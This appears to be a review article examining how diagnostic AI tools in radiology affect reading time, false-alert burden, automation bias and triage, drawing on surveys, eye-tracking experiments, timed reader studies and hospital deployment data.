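The study is stronger evidence against the view, expressed by a leader of AI research at Urbanside, that AI doesn't need to explain anything as long as users can see that it performs well. The chest tool had good published results and its users liked it, but they still checked its marks one by one. Dr. E said that the radiologist is still ultimately responsible. Lebovitz and colleagues don't think explanations alone would solve the problem, because radiologists also need time and a reason to read them. They also note that doctors ask a colleague for a second opinion only when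 they are in real doubt, whereas the AI gives one on every case, even the easy ones.

### A survey on false alerts

The survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* covers a more recent setting, a national US practice whose radiologists read scans remotely. The tool, Avicenna.ai's CINA version 1.0, checks head CTs for bleeding and overlays its result on the images. Of the 65 radiologists who responded, 23 specialised in the brain and nervous system. Few respondents trusted the tool when it contradicted them, and the group's answers about accuracy and workload were also mostly unfavourable.

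| Statement | Agreed, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| The AI rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 28 (43%) |
| It reduces the risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35%) |
| Extra time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 22 (34%) |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 21 (32%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32%) |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (31%) |
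| I would recommend continued use | 19 (29%) |
| The AI has reduced my interpretation time per head CT | 7 (11%) |

The researchers counted "neutral" together with "disagree" in these percentages, so the 58 radiologists who didn't agree that the AI saved time may include many who noticed no difference. Similarly, a third agreed that false alerts took more time than the tool was worth, but the other two thirds didn't necessarily think the tool was worthwhile.

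More radiologists agreed that the tool rarely misses an important bleed than that it identifies most bleeds, which is odd because a tool that does the first should also do the second. Some may have been thinking of small, unimportant bleeds when they answered the second. Others may have been so annoyed by the false alerts that they marked the tool down for accuracy in general. The survey measures how reliable the tool *seemed* to its users. The survey paper cites earlier research in which a tool that performed well seemed inaccurate because the condition was rare.

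Twenty-two of the radiologists' comments mentioned false alerts or low specificity. Calcium deposits, patient movement and streaks on the image all set off false alerts. Seven comments were complaints that results came late, sometimes after the radiologist had dictated the report, or not at all. Three mentioned consultations or second-guessing caused by false alerts. Thirteen were negative about the tool as a whole ("Please remove AI completely"), and four were positive.

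The researchers chose the statement about time and false alerts as their main outcome before collecting the answers. Among the specialists in the brain and nervous system, 12 of 23 agreed with it, compared with 10 of the other 42 radiologists. The groups are small, the p-value was 0.03, and the researchers call the comparison a source of hypotheses. If the difference is real, it may be because specialists gain less from help with a task they already do well. The researchers also warn that the radiologists who responded may not be typical of the practice.

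### What interviews can tell us about time

Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) interviewed radiologists in Germany before and after the introduction of an AI system for reading prostate MRI (*Radiologists' perspectives on the workflow integration of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection*). The most prominent barriers were delays to their work, additional steps and the system's unstable performance. Good usability and the radiologists' own good organisation helped. A lack of reasons for the results was not among the most prominent barriers. This fits the survey of the brain-bleed tool, where the main complaints were false alerts and late results.

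Interviews like these can reveal work that timing alone would miss or lump together. A measurement might show that reading with AI takes a minute longer, but only the radiologist can explain that she spent half of it waiting for the software to load. Explaining the AI's results would not shorten that wait, so the difference affects the choice of remedy. Such accounts are fairly rare. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of AI in routine use and found that many focused on the software's performance and neglected users' experience.

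However, interviews and surveys cannot show how much time AI adds or saves, because radiologists have to compare the current case with their memory of others, and they may remember the slow, flagged scans more readily. The seven radiologists who thought the brain-bleed tool saved them time could also be wrong. Measured reading times from a national teleradiology programme are better evidence on that point.

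Self-reports are even weaker evidence about skipped checks. Only 4 of the 65 radiologists agreed that they scrutinise a scan less thoroughly when the AI labels it negative. Few professionals would want to admit this, even anonymously, and someone who has gradually started looking less closely may not know it. The survey paper acknowledges that the figure doesn't show how often this happens.

Observation avoids some of these problems. Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists return to the images after an AI result, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They report that radiologists in all three departments spent additional time, even on simple cases. But they didn't time the readings, and a second reader almost inevitably adds some time. The setting may also have lengthened the checks, since a radiologist may be more thorough when she is explaining her work to students and a researcher is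 taking notes beside her than when she is alone at the end of a shift.

### Measuring mental workload

Few radiology studies have measured mental workload, either with questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX or with eye tracking and pupil size. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, searched for studies from January 2015 to January 2026 that measured clinicians' workload or burnout with an established questionnaire. Of the 21 they found, 13 were about software that writes up consultations and only three were about imaging. None of the 21 used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI output.

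The three imaging studies disagree, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. One reported a lower workload for radiology trainees who used an AI support tool but gave no figures. In another, 12 radiology residents in Zambia used AI to diagnose pneumonia on chest X-rays and rated their workload as low, at 1.86 on a seven-point scale. That study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the AI lowered their workload.

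The most informative of the three comes from Wenderott's group and again concerns prostate MRI. According to Gong and colleagues, it covered 91 cases, and mean reading time rose by almost half with AI, from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, while scores on the NASA-TLX, a measure of perceived workload, didn't change significantly. Those scores don't show that diagnostic AI may increase cognitive demands, as Gong and colleagues take the study to suggest. Radiology Business identifies the software as Quantib Prostate, a web-based system, and quotes the researchers as saying that their results don't support the expectation that AI makes radiology more efficient. The complaints from the interviews may explain why reading took longer without feeling clearly more demanding, since waiting for a result and clicking through additional steps take time but not much thought.

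Eye tracking can show where some of the extra time goes. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes around suspected nodules and once without. The researchers simulated the boxes and made them right about 80% of the time. The main analysis covers only X-rays with a correctly marked nodule. With the boxes, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at it, and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image.

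Matsumoto and colleagues call this pattern "find fast, verify thoroughly". But the longer look at the nodule accounts for only about a quarter of the extra time. The radiologists' eyes also covered more of the lungs when the boxes were there, so much of the rest may have gone on searching elsewhere. This is somewhat reassuring, because one might expect a box to narrow the search. (In an earlier mammography study that the paper cites, readers using AI did cover less of the breast.)

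All three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first, then without them at least two weeks later. By then they had practised on the same images and software, which alone could have made them faster. The order of the readings may therefore explain some or all of the 4.9-second difference.

A short reading time isn't always a good sign. One of the three radiologists was by far the fastest and agreed with 99% of the correct boxes. But on the 12 X-rays that had a false box and no nodule, this radiologist got 2 right with the boxes and 7 right without them. The other two got 11 and 10 right with the boxes and all 12 without. Twelve images are too few for firm conclusions, but the fastest radiologist seems to have saved time by accepting boxes that the others checked and rejected.

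Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI Lab*, measured pupil size as well as eye movements. At a laboratory set up by Leiden University Medical Center and Philips, four radiologists read 32 low-dose chest CTs in an ordinary image viewer and in one with marked findings. The software presented the marks as AI output, but people had made them by hand. Average reading time was 4.1 minutes without the marks and 3.9 minutes with them, a difference that was not significant. With the marks, the radiologists' pupils were slightly smaller and their eyes rested on each point for a shorter time. Paalvast and colleagues interpret both changes as a sign of lower mental load.

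That interpretation is uncertain. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the extra graphics in the viewer with the marks may have brightened the screen. Experienced radiologists typically have shorter fixations, but a drop in fixation length doesn't necessarily mean that a radiologist is under less strain. Marks placed by hand probably include fewer false alerts than a real tool's output, so the radiologists may have had little to reject. Even if the marks made these CTs easier to read, the experiment left out much of the work that the radiologists in the brain-bleed survey complained about.

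## Timed experiments comparing reading with and without AI

The eye-tracking studies had three or four readers each, while *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) timed 227 radiologists as they read chest X-rays with and without AI. The software gave them probabilities but no reasons. It added about 6 seconds to a reading of two and a half minutes and, on average, didn't make the radiologists more accurate. In two much smaller experiments, where software marked or highlighted places on the image, radiologists read about 20 to 25% faster. The faster reading doesn't prove the AI results were quick to check, because a reader can also save time by searching less or by not checking at all.

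### Probabilities without reasons

The software in the large experiment was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it gives a probability for each of 14 findings. Agarwal and colleagues released the first version of their paper in July 2023, so the experiment used an older tool than those now on sale.

The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. The system also recorded their active time, though the researchers hadn't explicitly told them it would.

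The radiologists worked in three groups:

- 159 read 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four combinations of AI and history.
- 33, all staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients four times, once under each combination, with at least two weeks between sessions.
- 35 read 50 patients without AI and then read the same 50 again with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai judge every case and took the average of their opinions as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When the researchers instead used the pooled opinion of participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of them.

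When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy didn't change. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

A reading took 154 seconds with the X-ray alone and 5.9 seconds longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11 seconds). These figures exclude the 35 radiologists who always used AI second, because they had practised by then. The clinical history added 8.1 seconds. Radiologists must have spent some of the 5.9 seconds reading the AI's probabilities, so either they hardly checked them, or the checking took about as long as the AI saved elsewhere.

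One would expect little checking, since bare probabilities, like the 7% risk score, are hard to verify. A small average could also include long checks in a few cases of disagreement. Because the software never gave reasons, the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have saved any of the 6 seconds.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's average effect on accuracy was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Confident predictions that a finding was absent improved radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure, and less accurate when they were already confident that nothing was there. Radiologists who use extra information correctly shouldn't become less accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that caused the losses.

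They described how a radiologist combines her own opinion with the AI's prediction as follows:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b \times E + d \times \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability she would give without AI, $p$ is the probability she gives with it, and $E$ is the strength of the evidence in the AI's prediction (the logarithm of its likelihood ratio). For someone who reasons perfectly, $b$ and $d$ both equal 1, and $E$ includes only evidence she doesn't already have.

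In the version that best fitted the data, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. They also found that the radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray, and they call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*.

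An invented example shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain lung finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 10%. The AI gives 40%, which on its own looks like evidence for the finding because it is well above 15%. With the weights from the experiment, she would raise her estimate to about 17%. But the AI may be responding to the same shadow she has already considered. If it gives about 40% for shadows like this whether or not the patient has the finding, its estimate adds no information, and she should stay at 10%.

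If she gave the AI full weight and still counted the shadow twice, she would end up at about 30%. Automation neglect reduces the error in a case like this. Training radiologists to trust the AI more would be risky without also teaching them when its evidence overlaps with theirs. Giving a reason for the AI's prediction might help, since a radiologist who knew it was based on the same shadow could discount it, but the experiment didn't test this.

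As in the example, radiologists on average raised their own estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, whereas perfect reasoning would have lowered them. However, this account rests on a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance. Individuals also varied a lot, and about 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with AI.

Because radiologists make these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who uses AI. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction, and seeing the prediction saves her no time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without it. If they combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to radiologists using AI. However, the calculation considers only one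 finding at a time.

### Experiments in which AI saved time

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for cerebral aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst) on MR angiography, a form of MRI that shows the arteries. Each reader assessed 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with suspected aneurysms marked by the commercial software mdbrain (version 4) and once without the marks.

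Mean reading time was 179.4 seconds without AI and 136.0 seconds with it, a drop of 24%. Sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 88% to 97%, while specificity stayed at 79%. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier aneurysm experiment, with three radiology readers and three students, that found mixed effects on reading time.

Lemke and colleagues tested four commercial AI tools on chest X-rays in a 2026 study, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each tool. Three of the five were significantly faster with AI, and their median reading times fell by 6 to 17 seconds per case, while four of the five felt more confident.

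None of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several pairings of a radiologist and a tool did worse than the radiologist alone, because they produced more false positives. With five radiologists, four tools and five types of finding, there were 100 combinations, so a few could look worse by chance.

*Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* (Ghahroudi, Ahmadinejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with mammograms at a cancer institute in Tehran. Four radiologists assessed 40 examinations, half of them with AI. Their mean time for 20 examinations was 19.5% lower with AI, falling from 404.9 to 325.8 seconds, or from roughly 20 seconds per examination to 16. Their accuracy was 76.9% without AI and 80.0% with it, not a significant difference. The AI alone was 90% accurate.

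This software gave the radiologists a partial explanation by showing a heatmap along with its prediction and a probability. The researchers hadn't checked whether the heatmaps highlighted the actual abnormalities, and they warn that a misleading heatmap could direct attention to the wrong place.

Ghahroudi and colleagues review earlier experiments on breast imaging, which had conflicting results. In one, 25 radiologists read 24% faster with AI. In another, with 14 radiologists, AI made no significant difference to speed. In a third, with 10 readers, breast specialists became faster and general radiologists slower.

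### Where the saved time comes from

Researchers can't tell from total reading time whether the AI's marks led radiologists to abnormalities sooner, as intended, or whether radiologists searched or checked less. To find out whether radiologists checked the AI's results, researchers have to observe how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong.

Half of the 20 scans in the aneurysm study contained at least one false mark, usually on a normal structure that resembles an aneurysm, such as a loop in an artery. The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). A reader who checked thoroughly should have given the same rating with the mark as without it. The table shows how often the readers gave the falsely marked places a 1.

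| Readers, three in each group | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 228.2 s | 164.1 s | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 156.5 s | 126.2 s | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 153.5 s | 117.9 s | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents saved the most time and were misled most by the false marks. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings when they saw the marks, compared with 9 when they didn't. In a hospital, each of those extra scans would take up time on the scanner and a radiologist's time to read it, offsetting some of the minute saved on the first scan. But the residents also gained the most from correct marks, finding 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it.

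This looks like automation bias, but the residents may still have checked the marks. A resident with less than a year in neuroradiology can look carefully at a marked loop and still not feel sure enough to rule out an aneurysm, especially since the software doesn't show what is suspicious about it. Kim and colleagues had also shown all the readers five correct marks beforehand to build their trust in the software. If a reader has good reason to think the marks are usually right, it is sensible to be more suspicious of a marked artery, even though this will sometimes mislead her.

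The neuroradiologists' results are the best evidence that checking can be both quick and careful. They read 36 seconds faster with AI and gave the falsely marked places a rating of 1 just as often as before. They may still have searched the unmarked arteries less, but the results probably wouldn't show this because Kim and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm.

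That omission matters because many of the readers assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about misses. Readers also warned that AI results encourage complacency and that radiologists should still deliberately check all the arteries. A radiologist who stops doing so is also skipping a check, even though the software has left no mark for her to accept or reject.

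The finding that radiologists in Munich were too ready to believe an AI is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. Giving any weight to a wrong result makes a reader less accurate on that case. An experiment that tests only false marks can therefore find what appears to be automation bias even in readers who trust the AI too little overall. To judge whether readers trust it too much overall, we also have to count the correct results they ignored.

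### Before or after a first opinion

Reading X-rays without AI first might protect radiologists from automation bias. The 35 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' third group worked roughly this way. They moved towards the AI's predictions about as much as the first group, who saw the AI results and X-rays together, and AI had about the same effect on their accuracy. Forming an opinion first therefore didn't noticeably protect them from the AI's mistakes.

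But this comparison is weak evidence about the order of display, because the groups had different people and schedules. The 35 radiologists also gave their first opinions in an earlier round of reading, not just before they saw the AI's predictions. Someone who has just committed to a diagnosis might defend it more strongly. The comparison doesn't help with reading time either, because these radiologists had always practised before they saw the AI's predictions.

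Kim and colleagues instead told their readers to examine the marks before the original images. That order may have increased the time saved, and it may also have made the false marks more persuasive. Measuring either effect would require the same readers to use both orders, with the order assigned at random for each scan.

### Readers, practice and case mix

Practice can change reading time far more than AI does. In the Vietnamese group, readings without AI were about 80 seconds shorter in the fourth session than in the first, more than ten times the effect of the AI. If readers always use AI last, practice will tend to make it look as if AI saves time.

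In the mammography experiment, radiologists read the cases without AI first in each of the three image collections, so they had more practice by the time they used AI. The cases with AI also came from different patients, whose images may have been easier to read. Either difference could explain why reading with AI was 4 seconds faster per examination. Ghahroudi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the order and recommend randomising it. In the aneurysm study, each session included some scans with AI and some without, so practice affected both.

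When readers see the same scan twice, researchers separate the readings with a washout period so that the readers forget what they saw. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether two weeks was long enough. Radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so they had apparently forgotten it. The chest X-ray study in Munich also used a two-week gap. Its readers would still have remembered how to use the software, though, so if they read without AI first, practice would explain part of the 6 to 17 seconds.

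The number of readers matters at least as much as the number of readings. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their time analysis using only the first set of cases that each radiologist in the first two groups read. This removed any effect of earlier conditions but meant comparing different people. The estimated effect of AI changed from 6 seconds slower to 6 seconds faster, with a margin of error of about 31 seconds. Even with 192 radiologists, individuals differed too much for this comparison to detect an effect of a few seconds.

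Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 208 readings, and they collected 360. But only nine people did the readings, 40 each, and one person's readings largely reflect that person's habits. Each experience level in the table had three readers, so one unusually cautious neuroradiologist could have changed the result for that group.

The aneurysm scans were also far from an ordinary day's work. Every scan had at least one mark. Kim and colleagues quote typical figures for such software, with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, and assume that 2% of patients have an aneurysm. With those figures, the software would flag about 18% of scans, and only about one flag in ten would be correct. (The paper gives a positive predictive value of 11.3%, but that is the ratio of correct flags to false ones.)

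More than 80% of scans would therefore have no mark, and the experiment can't show how long radiologists would spend on those. The readers were also looking only for aneurysms in the arteries at the front of the brain, a much narrower task than usual, so they could leave more of the search to the software.

About half of the mammograms in the Tehran experiment were suspicious or malignant, far more than in routine screening. The Munich chest X-ray study included consecutive patients, so its mix of cases is the closest to everyday practice. Two of its five radiologists were not significantly faster with AI.

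## Reading times in hospitals that use AI

Radiologists in a hospital read whatever scans arrive, get interrupted and can ignore the AI, whereas in an experiment they read scans that the researchers chose. Hospital software records when they open a scan and finish the report, so researchers can time tens of thousands of readings. The results are mixed. Radiologists at one hospital read chest X-rays slightly faster when they could see AI results, but radiologists at three screening centres slowed down after the centres began using an older version of the same software. In a national teleradiology programme, head CTs that the AI wrongly flagged for bleeding took about a minute longer to read than other head CTs without bleeding, though they may have been harder to read anyway.

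### Switching AI results on and off

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital from September to December 2021. Commercial AI software analysed every chest X-ray, but the radiologists could see its results for only two of the four months. The researchers therefore knew which X-rays the AI had flagged even in the months when its results were hidden.

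The software looked for eight kinds of abnormality. It outlined each one and scored it from 0 to 100%, and 15% or more counted as a finding. Reading time ran from opening the X-ray to transcribing the report.

| Chest X-rays | AI hidden | AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| No finding by the AI | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| At least one finding by the AI | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

Shin and colleagues suggest that a clean AI result gives radiologists the confidence to decide faster, whereas a finding makes them spend time judging whether the AI is right. The data fit the first part well but support the second less clearly, because X-rays with a finding took only 0.2 seconds longer to read with AI than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists may have spent time checking those findings, but if so, the AI saved them about as much time on other parts of reading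 those X-rays.

Reading time also rose with the AI's score, by 0.06 seconds per point when the score was hidden and 0.09 when it was visible. An X-ray that scored 80 thus took about 5 seconds longer to read than one that scored 0 when the score was hidden, and about 7 seconds longer when it was visible. The gap widened because radiologists read low-scoring X-rays faster when they could see the score, so it isn't evidence that they spent extra time checking high scores.

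The two periods weren't quite comparable. The AI found something on 44.5% of X-rays in the months when its results were hidden and on 37.4% in the months when they were shown. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists picked easier X-rays when they could see the scores on the worklist. With the same mix of X-rays in both periods, the times in the table imply an average saving of about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5.

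A bigger problem for measuring the burden of checking AI results is that the researchers dropped all readings over 51 seconds, which made up 12% of the total. Many of these were probably interrupted. But if a radiologist spent a minute checking a doubtful finding against the patient's earlier X-rays, the analysis left that reading out. The study also didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether radiologists missed anything on the X-rays they read faster.

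### Slower reading at three screening centres

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), a different group from the aneurysm researchers, found almost the reverse in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*. They studied three South Korean health screening centres that adopted the AI software Lunit INSIGHT CXR in March 2020. The median time from opening to closing a report rose from 14 seconds in November 2019 to 19 seconds in August 2020.

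With AI, readings of normal X-rays took about 22% longer, and readings of abnormal X-rays took about 15% less time. These percentages come from the paper's regression coefficients, which were 0.20 for normal X-rays ($e^{0.20} \approx 1.22$) and −0.16 for abnormal ones. The paper reports the coefficients as 0.2 seconds added and 0.2 seconds saved, but they can't be seconds, because nine in ten X-rays were normal and the median rose by five seconds. They fit the medians only if they are natural logarithms. For example, the model's baseline for a normal X-ray is 2.31, which would be an implausibly short reading in seconds but is the logarithm of about 10 seconds.

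AI sped up the reading of normal X-rays in one study and slowed it in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Hospital study (Shin and colleagues) | Screening study (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | AI visible or hidden, by month | Before and after adoption |
| Readers | 11 at one hospital | 3, one at each centre |
| X-rays timed | 18,680 | 5,918 |
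| Longest reading included | 51 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Meaning of "normal" | The AI found nothing | The radiologist reported nothing abnormal |
| Where the AI result appeared | On the analysed image, with a score on the worklist | On a separate image |

The last row probably matters most. At the screening centres, radiologists looked at the original X-ray and then at a second image with the AI result, even when the AI had found nothing. At the hospital, radiologists could see a low score on the worklist before they opened the X-ray. Kim and colleagues report that the screening software later gained the same feature, which they expected to shorten reading.

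False alerts may also have contributed. The software flagged about 20% of the screening X-rays, and the radiologists reported more than half of those as normal. The screening study counts these X-rays as normal, while Shin and colleagues would have counted them among the X-rays with a finding. But the software flagged only 12% of the normal X-rays, so false alerts could explain the whole 22% rise only if they nearly tripled the reading time. That could happen when a reading takes only ten seconds, but an extra image on every X-ray is a simpler explanation.

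Reading times also vary between radiologists. By the model's estimates, the slowest of the three screening radiologists took about five times as long over a normal X-ray as the fastest. With so few radiologists, a change in one radiologist's habits between 2019 and 2020 could look like an effect of AI.

### What a false alert costs

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how much reading time a false alert adds. The researchers studied head CTs that radiologists read remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool was CINA version 1.0, the version that the teleradiologists in the survey complained about. The researchers analysed 61,704 consecutive scans from January 2023 to February 2024, when the tool was in use, and compared reading times with those from August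 2021 to May 2022, before it was introduced.

Measured against the radiologist's report, the tool had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Only 2.7% of the scans showed bleeding, so the positive predictive value was 21.1%, close to the 22% in the invented head CT example.

| Head CTs | Number | Mean reading time | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before AI | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s | 6 min 48 s |
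| No bleed, not flagged | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s | 6 min 53 s |
| No bleed, false alert | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s | 8 min 7 s |
| Bleed, flagged | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Bleed, missed by the AI | 384 | 14 min 23 s | 13 min 35 s |

On average, a scan with a false alert took 62 seconds longer to read than an unflagged scan from the same period that showed no bleeding. If the alerts caused all of that difference, they added about 77 hours of reading to the programme over 14 months. There were almost four false alerts for every correct one, so each correct alert came with nearly four minutes of extra reading. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 1,192 flagged bleeds radiologists would otherwise have missed, which can't be determined from reading times.

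But the alerts probably didn't cause all of the extra reading time. A data sheet for the study, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation*, links the false alerts to image artefacts, calcium deposits, areas damaged by a stroke and changes after surgery. A scan of someone who has had brain surgery, for example, takes longer to report whether or not the AI flags it.

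The chest X-ray study shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. In the months when radiologists could see the AI results, X-rays with a finding took 7.8 seconds longer than the others. But the gap was already 5.3 seconds when nobody could see them, and the X-rays with a finding took about the same time in both periods. Someone with data only from the months with visible results might have attributed the whole 7.8 seconds to checking. For the head CTs, the researchers could test for a similar gap by running the tool on scans from before its introduction and seeing how long radiologists had spent on those it would have wrongly flagged. Until someone does that, 62 seconds is best treated as a high estimate.

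The same caution applies to the missed bleeds, which took 49 seconds longer to read than the flagged ones. The flags may have saved time by showing radiologists where to look. However, the bleeds that the software misses are often subtle, and radiologists would need longer to find and identify them.

Unlike chest X-rays, unflagged head CTs didn't become faster to read. Scans without bleeding took about 18 seconds longer on average than before AI. False alerts account for only about 5 of those seconds, and the other 13 come from scans that the tool didn't flag. Radiologists may have spent that time looking at the negative result, or something else may have changed between the two periods. A negative result covers only bleeding, so it's not surprising that it saved no time.

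### Fewer rejections over the years

Checking time may also change as radiologists get used to a tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 CTs for suspected pulmonary embolism from a US academic health system, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the relevant slice, where a heatmap highlighted the suspicious region.

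Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones, but these rates don't measure how often they relied on the AI. About nine in ten scans showed no clot, so a radiologist who never looked at the AI would still agree with nearly all of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later cases that the flags they doubted were often real clots. In that case they now miss fewer clots and can reasonably check the alerts faster. Or they may have developed automation bias and stopped examining the flagged arteries closely, so that some patients now take blood thinners they don't need. Either explanation would account for the fall in rejections, and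 either might also make reading faster.

To tell the two apart, specialists who couldn't see the AI results would have to review flagged scans from both years. If most of the additional flags that radiologists accepted in the second year were correct, that would suggest learning. Repeat scans can't settle the question, because fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot can form or dissolve in that time. The rejection rate may also have fallen because the patients, the radiologists or the tool's interface changed, or because radiologists worried about liability if they overruled the AI.

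In the first year, the most sceptical 5% of radiologists rejected at least about 65% of the AI's positive results. That threshold fell to 30% by year two but was back up to about 50% by year five, which doesn't look like steadily growing complacency. But these rates are based on few results per person. The typical radiologist signed about five of these scans a month, and the AI flagged roughly one in ten, so a 50% rejection rate could mean three or four rejections in a year.

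The researchers also found that radiologists moved the pointer over the preview image for about a third of alerts. The quarter of radiologists who did this least and the quarter who did it most both agreed with about 81% of positive results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did it least ignored the alerts and relied on their own reading, while those who did it most examined the alerts and found reasons to reject some. If so, two radiologists can have the same rejection rate even though only one of them is checking. The data can't be used to measure how long the checks took, because every look is recorded as exactly one minute.

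The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before AI and 3.72 hours with it. The researchers call this stable, although the nine-minute increase is about twice its standard error. The measure also includes hours of waiting, so it can't detect a short check of an AI result. If each alert added two minutes to a reading, the average over all scans would rise by only 13 seconds.

Each radiologist also signed about twice as many of these scans per month as before, 10.4 instead of 5.3. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see a possible gain in productivity but also mention changes in staffing. Since 187 radiologists signed the scans in the AI period, compared with 309 before it, the health system may simply have given this work to fewer people.

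### Shorter queues

Triage can shorten the wait for a report even if radiologists read no faster. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes an extreme case in which the median time to a report fell from 512 minutes to 19 for non-urgent head CTs that the AI flagged. The radiologists didn't know that the software had reordered their worklist and never saw its results, so they spent no time checking them.

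*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) collected results from many hospitals, and a few of these studies measured waiting and reading separately. In the pulmonary embolism deployment mentioned earlier, turnaround fell by about 12 minutes, but reading time barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.3 minutes. Another of the studies, *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020), found that the median wait for head CTs with bleeding fell by almost four minutes. The median reading took 83 seconds longer, though this difference was not significant.

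Triage helps most where scans would otherwise wait a long time. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) measured how long flagged head CTs waited before a radiologist opened them. The average wait fell from more than 11 hours to 70 minutes for outpatients, but the drop from 85 to 72 minutes for emergency patients was not significant. This is presumably because radiologists already read emergency scans first.

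A later study found no benefit. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) compared a period with AI triage to a period without it at one centre. Radiology Business reports that the study covered 9,954 head CTs and that the average turnaround for scans with bleeding was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it.

To reorder the queue, a triage alert also has to arrive before the radiologist opens the scan. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists had on average already opened 98% of flagged scans when the alert appeared. The tool therefore worked almost entirely as a concurrent reader, although its designers had built it for triage.

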